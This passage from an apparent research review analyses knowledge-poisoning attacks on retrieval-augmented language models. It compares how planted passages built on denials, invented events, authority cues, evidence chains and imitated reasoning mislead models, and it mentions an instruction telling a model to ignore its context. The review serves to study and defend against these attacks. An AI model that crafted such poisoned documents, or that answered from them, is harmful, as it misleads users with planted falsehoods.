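Success rates varied widely between models, which the averages don't show, and DenialRAG's fell more than CorruptRAG's on the newer and larger ones. CorruptRAG also did much worse here than in its own paper. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, its rewritten version succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 85% in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two groups used different question samples and scoring rules, so a success rate from one paper is a poor benchmark for an attack in another.

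### Taking the denial apart

To find out which parts matter, Zhurekbay and colleagues changed one thing at a time and retested the passage on four models: Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The table shows the average success rate across the four.

| Passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 79.0% | 76.8% | 70.2% | 75.3% |
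| One-sentence denial, no story | 75.8% | 73.5% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Correction story that does not name the correct answer | 70.8% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 66.5% |
| No evidence weaving | 69.5% | 67.2% | 59.0% | 65.2% |
| Denial moved to the last sentence | 65.0% | 67.8% | 57.2% | 63.3% |
| No denial, target answer only | 58.5% | 64.2% | 52.0% | 58.2% |

Removing the denial reduced attack success the most, by an average of 17.1 points. Success fell in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by between 8 and 24 points.

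Most of the benefit comes from the denial itself, not from the reason given for it. A single sentence rejecting the correct answer recovers 12.5 of the 17.1 points. The rest of the correction story adds 7 points on MS-MARCO but only about 3 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and with 100 questions per set, a 3-point gain could be chance. If the models weighed evidence perfectly, most of the benefit should come from the two-part finale, because a bare denial doesn't explain why several sources would make the same mistake. Instead, they seem to respond largely to a confident claim that the other number is wrong.

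Naming the number being rejected also matters. A full correction story that never mentions 23 did worse, on average, than a one-sentence denial that does. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a correction that omits the number does not tie the rejection to the answer the model would otherwise give. The result also supports the earlier design of CorruptRAG, which names the rejected answer.

The most surprising result is that moving the denial to the end lowers average success by 12 points. The content is the same, and in the Chicago Fire passage the denial only moves from the third sentence to the fourth. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a late denial gives the model more opportunity to keep or recover the correct answer first. But the model does not begin its answer until it has processed the whole prompt, and the denial already comes late in the original passage. A simpler explanation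 is that the altered passage ends by discussing 23, while the original ends by repeating 24.

Two other experiments fit that explanation. CorruptRAG's fixed wording also did worse when it ended with the dismissal instead of the target answer. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built up an attack in stages and tested each one on Natural Questions with DeepSeek-V3.2. Against a system without defences, success rose from 65% to 80% at the stage that put the target answer in both the first and last sentences. That stage also tied the text more closely to the question and added vague references to authorities, so the improvement may not come from the ending alone.

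### ToxicRAG's invented events

A ToxicRAG passage is longer, at up to 220 words, and tells a story. It starts with the answer that people used to accept, describes discoveries or decisions that overturned it, and lists institutions that now endorse the target answer. One example question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise, and the target answer is Hugh Grant, who was also in the film. The passage says that earlier cast lists credited Wise, but that newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a labelling error.

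The attacker tests the story on a model, as in PoisonedRAG, and allows up to two revisions. This testing seems to contribute little, since the unrevised story already produced much of the success in the researchers' trials. Some short passages did worse, and the best results came from limits of 150 to 250 words.

The results in *ToxicRAG* range from 61% to 91%, as scored by a judge. The table gives the range across four models for each attack.

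| Question set | Genuine passages | ToxicRAG | AuthChain | CorruptRAG, rewritten | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 86–91% | 80–83% | 73–77% | 30–46% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% | 67–70% | 55–63% | 22–46% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% | 53–61% | 58–62% | 34–43% |

ToxicRAG had the highest rate in 11 of the 12 combinations and tied with CorruptRAG in the other. Its lead over the next-best attack was at most 11 points, and each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions. The researchers ran the attacks separately without fixing the question sample, so different attacks may have been tested on different questions. All four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

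The small collections are a more serious limitation, because they left out almost all the passages that would normally compete with the planted one. On MS-MARCO, which had the largest test collection, the retriever placed a planted passage of any kind in the top five for only 66% of questions with ToxicRAG, compared with 83% for CorruptRAG's rewritten version. If every success required a planted passage in the top five, ToxicRAG succeeded in at least 92% of the cases where one was there, and CorruptRAG in 70% to 75%. ToxicRAG's story seems more convincing than CorruptRAG's two sentences but harder to retrieve, and that disadvantage would probably grow in the full MS-MARCO collection.

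Small models may also accept stories that a larger one would reject. In one published example, the poisoned document cites a made-up reform of the meteorological calendar to claim that early fall is now in January and February, and the model repeats the claim. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often such absurd claims succeed.

### Denials and update claims compared

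The Willoughby passage shows how the two forms overlap. It is worded like an update, with an old answer and a new one. Strictly, an update claim requires a change in the world, not just in the records. If the contracts exposed an error, Greg Wise never played the part, so the passage is in substance a denial.

Wang and colleagues define the strict form precisely. The attacker asks a public model for facts related to the question, as a stand-in for what the target system probably knows. Call these facts F. The attacker then invents an event e that meets three conditions:

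- F and e do not contradict each other.
- F and e together imply the target answer.
- e rules out the correct answer even without F.

One example is a question about who runs Apple. A passage that simply names someone else contradicts well-known facts, but a passage that reports a recent handover leaves those facts true of the past. A model rated how strongly each attack's passages conflicted with F, from 0 (no conflict) to 3 (direct conflict). PURPOSE passages averaged 1.1 to 1.3, depending on the question set, and PoisonedRAG passages 2.6 to 2.9. The same model helped write the PURPOSE passages, so its scores for them may be too low.

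No event after 2016 can change the number of episodes in Chicago Fire season 4, so the conditions cannot strictly hold for the running example. An attacker can come closest by describing a change in the record. Zhao and colleagues used the same question to demonstrate their attack, MONOLOGUE. The passage presents 23 as the established count, then introduces a dated production record that confirms 24, whereas DenialRAG's passage describes 23 as a misconception. Given the MONOLOGUE passage, the model answered 24.

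Such claims can work even when the fact cannot change. Wang and colleagues grouped the questions by whether the fact changes over time, is fixed but could be revised by new evidence, or is fixed by definition or by the scope of the question. The table shows PURPOSE's average success across five models without defences, counting only answers that supported the target answer and no other.

| Kind of fact | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
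|---|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | 82% | 88% | 77% |
| Fixed, but open to new evidence | 62% | 85% | 47% |
| Fixed by definition or scope | 77% | 86% | 46% |

Changeable facts had a large advantage over both kinds of fixed fact only on MS-MARCO. Some groups are small (Natural Questions has just 18 changeable questions), so the smaller differences mean little.

Zhao and colleagues argue that conceding the old answer works better than denying it, because modern models resist open contradiction, but the evidence is mixed. On Llama 3.1 8B, MONOLOGUE succeeded 82% of the time on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, compared with 65% and 49% for CorruptRAG's rewritten version. On MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG did better, with 60% against MONOLOGUE's 40%. The two attacks also differ in more than wording, because MONOLOGUE's attacker questions the target system beforehand and fits the story to its replies.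 The comparison did not include DenialRAG.

Wang and colleagues' results also give little reason to prefer an elaborate story when the system has no defences. In the staged test, adding an invented event to a bare statement of the target answer raised success only from 64% to 66%. They also tested CorruptRAG's rewritten version on GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-Plus, where it beat PURPOSE in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, averaging 79% against 70%. Each attack used its own target answers, and PURPOSE passages were harder to retrieve, so the comparison doesn't isolate persuasiveness. PURPOSE's advantage appears mainly in systems that check retrieved passages for conflicts.

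None of these experiments replaced a denial with an update claim while leaving the rest of the passage unchanged. The closest is CorruptRAG's test of deleting keywords, which showed no clear difference.

### Replies that discuss both answers

A passage that names both 23 and 24 might lead the model to discuss both, and string matching counts any reply containing the target answer as a success, even if the reply rejects it. If such replies are common, string matching inflates the measured success rates of DenialRAG and CorruptRAG more than those of attacks that mention only the target answer.

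Zhang and colleagues' check seems to show the opposite. On MS-MARCO, string matching gave CorruptRAG's two versions success rates of 89% and 93%, while human readers gave 92% and 96%. The humans counted answers that string matching had missed because the model worded them differently. But the researchers checked whether the reply matched the target answer, and told their automatic judge to decide only whether the reply contained it. Neither criterion clearly covers a reply that mentions the target answer and rejects it. The system's prompt also asked for short answers, which left little room for discussion.

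Better evidence comes from comparing two papers that tested the same four attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with the same retriever. Zhurekbay and colleagues scored the attacks by string matching. Zhao and colleagues used a judge that required the reply to endorse the target answer, and they also required the planted passage to be among the top five retrieved. Each cell gives the rates for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, in that order.

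| Attack | Names the correct answer | String matching | Judged endorsement | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | No | 56%, 55%, 47% | 34%, 33%, 14% | 26 points |
| AuthChain | No | 83%, 78%, 75% | 58%, 63%, 33% | 27 points |
| Planted instruction | No | 84%, 92%, 85% | 49%, 56%, 48% | 36 points |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | Yes | 66%, 74%, 75% | 65%, 49%, 60% | 14 points |

CorruptRAG has the smallest gap, but it should have the largest if naming both answers inflated the string-matching score. The two groups used different questions and different versions of the attacks, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but they give no sign that string matching overstates CorruptRAG's success more than that of the other attacks.

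Wang and colleagues' judge had a separate label for replies that treated both answers as plausible. In systems without defences, this label never applied to more than 2% of replies to CorruptRAG from GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-Plus. Gemini 3 Flash hedged more often, but mostly in response to passages that did not explain the disagreement. On Natural Questions, it treated both answers as plausible in 15% of replies to PoisonedRAG and 5% of replies to PURPOSE. An explanation may therefore make the model more likely to choose one answer. ToxicRAG's high scores also suggest this, since its judge counted replies that debunked the target answer as failures. That judge agreed with the majority of three human readers on 285 of 300 examples.

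String matching overcounts successful attacks more when the system encourages the model to compare sources. Dahal and Xiong reviewed 20 replies that counted as successes only after they switched on TrustRAG, a defence that filters passages and asks the model to resolve contradictions. In 14 of the 20, the model mentioned the target answer while questioning or rejecting the planted passages. Those passages came from PoisonedRAG and did not name the correct answer, so string matching can make this error even when the planted text doesn't deny the correct answer.

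Whether exact string matching overstates or understates attack success also depends on the question set. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), replacing it with a judge raised the measured success rates on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but lowered them on TriviaQA.

DenialRAG remains the least certain case, because all of its published results use string matching. In its ablation, however, the version with the denial at the end names both answers just as the full passage does, so the model should discuss them about as much. That version still scored 12 points lower than the full passage, and only 5 points higher than the version with no denial. Naming both answers therefore cannot explain most of the 17.1-point effect, unless the order of the sentences also changes how often the model discusses them. Running a judge on the saved replies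 could show whether it does.

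## Authority, complete evidence and imitated reasoning

CorruptRAG, DenialRAG and ToxicRAG give the model a reason to distrust the genuine passages. AuthChain and AdversarialCoT instead try to make the false passage look like better evidence, without mentioning the genuine ones. AuthChain covers every part of the question and cites an institution, while AdversarialCoT imitates the way the target model reasons.

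### How AuthChain builds its document

*One Shot Dominance*, published in the 2025 Findings of EMNLP, a major language-processing conference, describes two obstacles for a single false document. Language models tend to favour answers that several retrieved documents share, and answers that agree with what they learned in training. The paper's attack, AuthChain, uses complete evidence to counter the first and authority to counter the second.

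A language model, GPT-4 in the main tests, writes the document in three stages. It first identifies the question's intent, meaning the kind of answer it calls for, such as a number of episodes in the running example. It then drafts a passage that gives the target answer and makes the intent explicit.

The second stage adds any entities and relations from the question that the draft lacks, and the researchers call the result a chain of evidence. In the third stage, the model picks an institution that suits the subject and writes a sentence, with a recent or near-future date, in which that institution confirms the target answer. The finished document combines the chain of evidence with that sentence.

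One example question is which French ace pilot and adventurer flew the aircraft L'Oiseau Blanc. The correct answer is Charles Nungesser, and the target answer is Georges Guynemer, another French ace. The poisoned document never mentions Nungesser. Its chain of evidence describes Guynemer as an ace, an adventurer and the pilot of L'Oiseau Blanc, which covers every entity and relation in the question. In its authority sentence, an aerospace federation is due to confirm the flight in 2025.

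"Complete" here means the text covers the whole question, not that it proves anything. Guynemer died in 1917, ten years before L'Oiseau Blanc disappeared while trying to cross the Atlantic.

### What each half achieves alone

The researchers tested the full document and each half on six models, using string matching to measure success. The table gives the average success rates, with PoisonedRAG for comparison.

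| Planted document | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 56.2% | 59.5% | 44.8% |
| Chain of evidence only | 61.8% | 72.5% | 56.7% |
| Authority only | 55.2% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| AuthChain, both halves | 77.8% | 87.0% | 81.5% |

The two halves look about equally strong, but they fail at different stages. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, the retriever missed about a third of the authority documents and far fewer of the chains of evidence. Assuming every success required the planted document, the authority documents succeeded about 85% of the time once retrieved, compared with about 65% for the chains of evidence. On HotpotQA, where the retriever found nearly all of both, the figures were 78% and 73%.

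The authority half seems to be more persuasive, while the chain of evidence makes the document easier to retrieve. On Natural Questions, the full document was no more convincing once retrieved (83%) than the authority half alone. The comparison is rough because the questions for which the retriever found the authority half may also have been easier to attack.

The attack also works without GPT-4 as the writer. Average success on HotpotQA fell from 87% with GPT-4 to about 82% with Qwen2.5-32B or Llama 3 70B, both of which the researchers ran on a single 24 GB graphics card.

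### A growing majority of correct documents

To test authority cues against the model's own knowledge, the researchers kept only the 118 of 600 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly without any retrieved text. They replaced the correct answer in genuine documents for these questions with a wrong one, then made a second version of each false document by adding AuthChain's authority cues. Correct documents made up half, two-thirds or three-quarters of the context.

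Each cell gives the attack success rate for the plain false documents, then for those with authority cues.

| Share of correct documents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 37.6% → 71.7% | 41.1% → 55.4% | 17.9% → 55.5% |
| Two-thirds | 14.5% → 52.1% | 16.2% → 40.2% | 7.6% → 43.5% |
| Three-quarters | 7.6% → 47.0% | 16.8% → 42.9% | 2.5% → 46.1% |

With three correct documents for every false one, false documents without authority cues had almost no effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, while those with cues still succeeded nearly half the time. GPT-4o resisted the documents without cues best of the three models, but adding cues removed almost all of that advantage.

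This is the best evidence that AuthChain's authority cues work, but it doesn't show that authority is the reason. The added text also restates the false answer in a sentence that repeats the question's entities, and the plain documents had no such addition. Testing a version with an extra sentence that repeats the answer without naming an institution would separate the effect of authority from that of repetition.

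### Complete evidence also helps correct answers

In a matching test with the roles reversed, the researchers rewrote 323 genuine documents as chains of evidence. The originals supported the correct answer but did not cover the whole question. GPT-4 wrote the competing false documents. Each cell gives the share of correct answers with the original documents, then with the rewritten ones.

| Share of false documents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
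|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 65.7% → 82.0% | 86.4% → 90.7% | 86.7% → 91.5% |
| Two-thirds | 62.1% → 80.2% | 81.5% → 87.9% | 83.8% → 90.4% |
| Three-quarters | 60.7% → 75.7% | 78.1% → 86.6% | 79.7% → 88.2% |

The rewriting helped in every case, so complete evidence works for true claims as well as false ones. The gains were 15 to 18 points on GPT-3.5 but only 4 to 9 on the two stronger models, which had less room to improve.

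The idea of a chain of evidence comes from an earlier study by the same group, *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?* (2024). Chang, Li and colleagues borrowed it from criminal procedure, where evidence must be relevant to the case and its pieces must support one another. They collected 1,336 questions that require several facts to answer, each with a text that covered the whole question, and replaced the correct answer in the text with a wrong one. They also made two incomplete versions, one with key sentences removed and one with specific entities replaced by more general terms.

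The complete false texts misled five models 85.4% of the time on average. Removing key sentences lowered this rate by 20.6 points, and generalising the entities lowered it by 16.2 points. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. On one question set, removing key sentences lowered the success rate from 93.7% to 43.5% with Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 91.5% to 89.8% with Llama 2 13B.

These figures overstate how much complete evidence helps an attacker, because the rest of the context was irrelevant text and no other document gave the correct answer. Part of the gap is also nearly inevitable, since a text missing a key sentence may no longer connect the false answer to the question.

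When the researchers removed one feature at a time, removing the intent reduced the attack's success rate the most, to 53.6%, compared with 64.4% without the relations and 78.4% without the entities. Making clear that a false document gives the kind of answer requested therefore seems to help the attack more than mentioning every name in the question.

Chang and colleagues also added chains of evidence to PoisonedRAG documents on HotpotQA, which raised average success from 62.6% to 73.6%. Their results are almost identical to those in *One Shot Dominance* for the three models that both papers tested. The two papers seem to report largely the same experiment, so this result does not count as separate support for AuthChain.

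### AuthChain on newer models

Other groups have since tested AuthChain and found lower success rates on some models. For GPT-4o, *One Shot Dominance* reports success rates of 81% on Natural Questions, 88% on HotpotQA and 84% on MS-MARCO. Zhurekbay and colleagues got 51%, 67% and 38% with the same retriever family and kind of scoring. They kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly, which makes an attack harder. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because their results on Llama 3.1 8B were close to the original results on Llama 3 8B.

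Their test also shows where AuthChain has an advantage over a plain false claim. The table averages the three question sets.

| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | +17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | +26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | +21 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | +18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | +13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | +1 |
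| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | −3 |

The chain of evidence and the institution, which set AuthChain apart, added nothing measurable on the two models at the bottom. These models still gave the target answer about 40% of the time, so they were still vulnerable to false documents. CorruptRAG's rewritten version succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-5.5, so a document's form can still matter a great deal on a newer model.

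### What else makes a document convincing

Research outside the attack literature offers some evidence about why AuthChain works on the other models. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages on both sides. They showed a model one paragraph for each side and counted how often it gave each paragraph's answer, which they called its win rate. They then edited paragraphs to see what changed the win rate.

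Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had little effect on the win rate or lowered it, compared with the harmless edit of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Making the text more relevant raised the win rate. Adding just an opening line that stated which question the text was about was enough to raise it, as was adding a single sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious.

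This fits AuthChain's chain of evidence and the copied question in PoisonedRAG. It fits AuthChain's use of authority less well, if authority works the way references are supposed to. But AuthChain's authority sentence also makes the document's answer obvious, and in Wan and colleagues' test a sentence that did this helped without mentioning any institution. Their models date from 2023 and their questions were about disputed issues rather than trivia, so the result casts doubt on the authority explanation but doesn't refute it.

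A newer experiment does find an effect of the source itself. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables that disagreed about one fact. The people, places and organisations in the tables were fictional, so the models could not have learned the answer in training. The researchers first asked each question without naming any sources, then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. They measured the effect of the sources as

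source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the answer in table A. Every pair appeared in both orders to cancel out any preference for the table that came first.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. When both tables had sources, the overall order was government, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. None of these sources existed, so a plausible name was enough to sway the models, and an attacker can write one into a document.

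Whether a passage has a source may matter more than what the source is. On Gemma 3 4B, attributing a table to a government agency moved the probability by 29.6 points against a table with no source, but by only 3.4 points against a table from a social media user. In the usual poisoning tests, few genuine passages name an authority for the fact in question, so a false passage that names one may benefit from the larger effect.

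Repeating a claim influenced the models more than the authority of its source did. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media user's table twice and the government's once, every model switched to the social media user's answer. Whether the two copies came from one user or two made little difference. When a single table named both users as its sources, however, the models still preferred the government's answer. They were apparently responding to repeated text rather than to the number of sources that agreed. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore their original preference for the government's answer.

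Repetition can work against a lone false passage or in its favor. When several genuine passages give 23 as the number of Chicago Fire episodes, they repeat the correct answer, which helps explain why plain false documents did so badly against a majority of correct ones. But AuthChain's document also repeats its target answer, giving it in both halves, so some of the effect that seems to come from an institution may come from repetition.

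In *Whose Facts Win?*, two copies of a social media user's table were enough to outweigh a government source, but AuthChain's authority cues remained effective against a three-to-one majority. Repetition may have had less effect in AuthChain's experiment because the genuine documents were worded differently, whereas the copies in *Whose Facts Win?* were identical. The experiments also used different models, and neither varied authority and repetition within a single passage.

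The number of authoritative institutions seems to matter little. *ToxicRAG* varied the number requested for each story from 5 to 25 and found only small changes in attack success. The test had no version without authorities, so it doesn't show whether including them helps.

### Recent dates

AuthChain's authority sentence contains both an institution and a date, and its tests do not separate their effects. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested dates alone by asking seven models to rank passages by relevance. For each search, a model ranked 100 passages. The researchers then put an invented publication date before each passage, from 1926 for the top-ranked to 2025 for the bottom-ranked, and asked the model to rank them again.

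Every model moved newer passages up. The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the collection, and one passage moved 95 places. The average effect was modest, since completely reversing the list would have shifted the top ten's average date by 90 years. Larger models generally changed their rankings less.

Fang and colleagues also compared pairs of passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant. They dated the passage the model chose to 1980 and the other to 2025. The model then switched to the other passage in up to 25% of cases on average. A date can therefore change how a model ranks two equally relevant passages. It is less clear that a date would change a model's answer when passages disagree about a fact, because these models were assessing relevance rather than truth.

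### AdversarialCoT's imitated reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Song and colleagues, who presented AdversarialCoT at the information-retrieval conference SIGIR in 2026, model the planted document on this text. They observed that reasoning models tend to begin by writing that they will go through the context, then move from one piece of evidence to the next, and finally combine the evidence. In their example, a model asked about Paula Deen's brother works through several passages that mention him before it names Earl W. Hiers.

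The attacker first asks the target system a few questions to learn its usual pattern of reasoning. An attacking model, Kimi K2 in these tests, then writes a document that reasons in the same way but arrives at the target answer. The attacker plants the document, asks the target question and reads the result. If the retriever missed the document, the attacking model makes it more relevant to the question. If the retriever found it but the target model rejected it, the attacking model looks in the target model's written reasoning for the evidence that led to the rejection and adds an argument against it. The attacking model can revise the document up to three times.

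The table gives the results before and after revision, with every outcome checked by hand.

| Model | Question set | Retrieval rate | Conditional success | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | MS-MARCO | 76% → 91% | 52.6% → 78.0% | 40% → 71% |
| Qwen3 | Natural Questions | 88% → 95% | 38.6% → 77.9% | 34% → 74% |
| Qwen3 | HotpotQA | 86% → 97% | 54.7% → 82.5% | 47% → 80% |
| GLM4.5 | MS-MARCO | 75% → 92% | 38.7% → 56.5% | 29% → 59% |
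| GLM4.5 | Natural Questions | 90% → 97% | 23.3% → 53.6% | 21% → 52% |
| GLM4.5 | HotpotQA | 85% → 96% | 45.9% → 74.0% | 39% → 71% |

The 59% entry for GLM4.5 on MS-MARCO is an error, because a retrieval rate of 92% multiplied by a conditional success rate of 56.5% gives 52%. Even with the lower figure, revision raised success by 23 to 40 percentage points in every case.

Most of the gain came from making the documents more convincing. Better retrieval alone would have raised the success rate from 34% to only about 37% on Natural Questions with Qwen3, and from 40% to 48% on MS-MARCO.

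Some of the gain may come from having more attempts. The first version and three revisions give the attacker four chances to find a document that works. If each had an independent 34% chance of success, at least one would succeed 81% of the time, more than the attack's 74%. The attempts are not independent, because when one version fails on a question, the next often will too. Still, a fair test of the feedback would compare these four attempts with four made without feedback.

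### Ordinary and reasoning models compared

Song and colleagues also compared an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a Qwen model of the same size that had been trained to reason using outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The hijacking instruction in this test was to ignore the context and give the target answer.

| Planted document | Ordinary 7B model | Reasoning 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence with the target answer | 32% | 24% |
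| Simple instruction | 34% | 25% |
| Hijacking instruction | 65% | 32% |
| PoisonedRAG | 58% | 51% |
| AdversarialCoT, before revision | 53% | 56% |
| AdversarialCoT, after revision | 72% | 74% |

The hijacking instruction succeeded half as often on the reasoning model, while PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by only 7 points. This would be expected if written reasoning helps a model distinguish instructions from evidence but does not help it detect false evidence. The two models' training also differs in other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that reasoning caused the difference.

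On the reasoning model, AdversarialCoT scored 74% and PoisonedRAG 51%, but only AdversarialCoT's documents were revised, so the gap is not a fair measure of what imitating reasoning adds. Before revision, AdversarialCoT led by 5 points, which could easily be chance in a test of this size.

However, the unrevised documents were retrieved less often than PoisonedRAG's (74% versus 99%). Among the documents that reached the reasoning model, those with imitated reasoning succeeded 76% of the time and PoisonedRAG's 52%. Imitation may make a document more persuasive but less likely to be retrieved. Researchers would need to give PoisonedRAG's documents the same rounds of revision to settle this.

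### The access AdversarialCoT needs

AdversarialCoT requires much more access than AuthChain, whose attacker never contacts the target system. The AdversarialCoT attacker has to read the model's reasoning and the list of retrieved passages, question the system repeatedly, and replace the planted document between rounds. A system that shows only its final answer would still reveal whether an attempt had failed, but not which evidence the model had relied on. The resources needed also grow quickly with each round, while the gains shrink.

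An attacker without this access might refine documents on a different model. Song and colleagues tested this by taking the documents they had refined on Qwen3, GLM4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 and trying each set on the other two models. The success rate fell by 6% to 65% in 15 of the 18 combinations of models and question sets, with the largest drops on Natural Questions. It rose in the other three, all of which targeted Qwen3, the easiest of the models to mislead.

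Documents refined on Qwen3 transferred worst, with their success rate falling by at least 31% in every case. Those refined on GLM4.5, the most resistant model, generally lost less. This suggests that an attacker would do better to refine documents on a more resistant model, although even then the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 fell by 20% to 35%.

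## How one passage compares with several

The attacks in the last two sections try to make one passage convincing enough to override several genuine ones. PoisonedRAG used the older approach of planting enough passages to outnumber the genuine ones. If two genuine passages give 23 as the number of Chicago Fire episodes, an attacker can plant three that give 24. The planted passages also fill the rest of the top five, so no other genuine passage can reach the model.

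### How many passages make a majority

Zhang and colleagues thought that PoisonedRAG worked only when its passages outnumbered those with the correct answer. Outnumbering them often takes fewer than five planted passages, since most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they checked had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five, and only a few had four. In a later benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that most of their Natural Questions queries retrieved just one passage with the correct answer. Two planted passages are enough to outnumber that passage, and one is enough to equal it in number.

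Zou and colleagues varied the number of PoisonedRAG passages from one to five among the five passages that the model received. They put the poisoned passages there themselves, so retrieval could not fail. The table gives the black-box version's success rates, measured by string matching.

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
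| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage succeeded about half the time, so PoisonedRAG can succeed without a majority. The success rate also did not jump at three passages, the point where planted passages are certain to outnumber genuine ones. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, the second passage added the most (28 and 21 points), which would make sense if the model usually had only one relevant genuine passage to weigh against the planted ones. On HotpotQA, each extra passage added between 10 and 14 points.

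Planting more passages than the system retrieves brings little further benefit. When Zou and colleagues planted more than five passages in a system that retrieved five, the success rate levelled off because the model still received only five passages.

Whether several planted passages are easier to detect than one depends on the detector. On HotpotQA, Dahal and Xiong's best detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage and none of the 96 with five, while the detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) caught 88% of attacks when all five retrieved passages were false and 10% when only one was.

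### One and five passages on the same questions

The most useful comparison is Dahal and Xiong's, from October 2026. They asked the same 100 questions from each question set with no planted passages, then with one PoisonedRAG passage per question, then with five. Contriever retrieved the passages, and the model received the top five. The table shows how many of the 100 replies contained the target answer.

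| Model | Question set | None planted | One planted | Five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 17 | 60 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 2 | 64 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HotpotQA | 8 | 57 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 19 | 80 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 5 | 72 | 98 |

Five passages did better than one in every row, by 20 to 38 replies. But the first passage added 43 to 67 replies, more than the other four together. An attacker who plants only one PoisonedRAG passage therefore still gets most of the successes that five would bring.

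The difference between one planted passage and five also appeared when passages were scored in other ways. In the main test, the retriever processed up to 512 tokens of each planted passage but only 128 of each genuine one. When Dahal and Xiong used the same limit for both on HotpotQA, the count rose from 66 with one planted passage to 95 with five. When they also switched to cosine similarity, it rose from 63 to 97.

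The 100 questions were not fully independent, because each group of ten shared its planted passages. With a budget of one passage per question, each group had ten. A passage written for one question could reach the top five for another, but this is probably rare, since PoisonedRAG passages seldom turned up for unrelated questions in Zou and colleagues' test. The grouping also makes the results less certain than those of 100 independent trials, but it is unlikely to explain gaps this large, which appear with three models.

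### When one of the five is enough

Dahal and Xiong tested whether the five passages worked only as a group. For each reply that contained the target answer, they deleted passages from the prompt and ran the model again. They did not retrieve replacements, and they kept the remaining passages in the same order.

Deleting all the planted passages usually removed the target answer. With five planted passages on Natural Questions, it did so in 87 of the 90 replies where the target answer had appeared only after the poisoning. The researchers then kept one planted passage at a time, and in 91 of the 92 successful cases, at least one of the five was enough on its own to produce the target answer. On HotpotQA, this was true of all 96 successes with Llama 3 8B and all 95 with Llama 3.1 70B. With Mistral-7B, it was true of at least 94% of successes in every setting.

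One passage is enough in 99% of successful cases, although planting one succeeds only 64% of the time. These figures are compatible because the removal test covers only the attacks that worked and requires just one of the five passages to be sufficient. The test does not measure how many of the failed single passages would have worked in the same conditions.

The test was also easier because it seems to have removed the genuine passages too. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, the target answer reappeared in 57 of 60 cases. If the genuine passages had stayed, the prompt would have been unchanged, and the answer should have reappeared in all 60. So "enough alone" apparently means that the passage works when nothing contradicts it. PoisonedRAG's attacker already selects passages that meet this condition.

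Injecting five passages instead of one therefore gives the attacker five chances to include a passage that works, and it pushes genuine passages out of the top five.

The extra chances matter because the passages differ. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write each one separately, with some randomness, and a filter for exact duplicates made no difference to the attack. Some versions are badly written. One question asked for the name of the CH3COO- ion, and the target answer was "sulfate ion", but the planted passage mentioned that the ion was typically known as the acetate ion, and GPT-3.5 gave that correct answer. Another version of the passage might have left out the correct name.

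A rough calculation shows how much extra chances could achieve. If each passage had an independent chance s of success, the chance that at least one of n would succeed is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)^n

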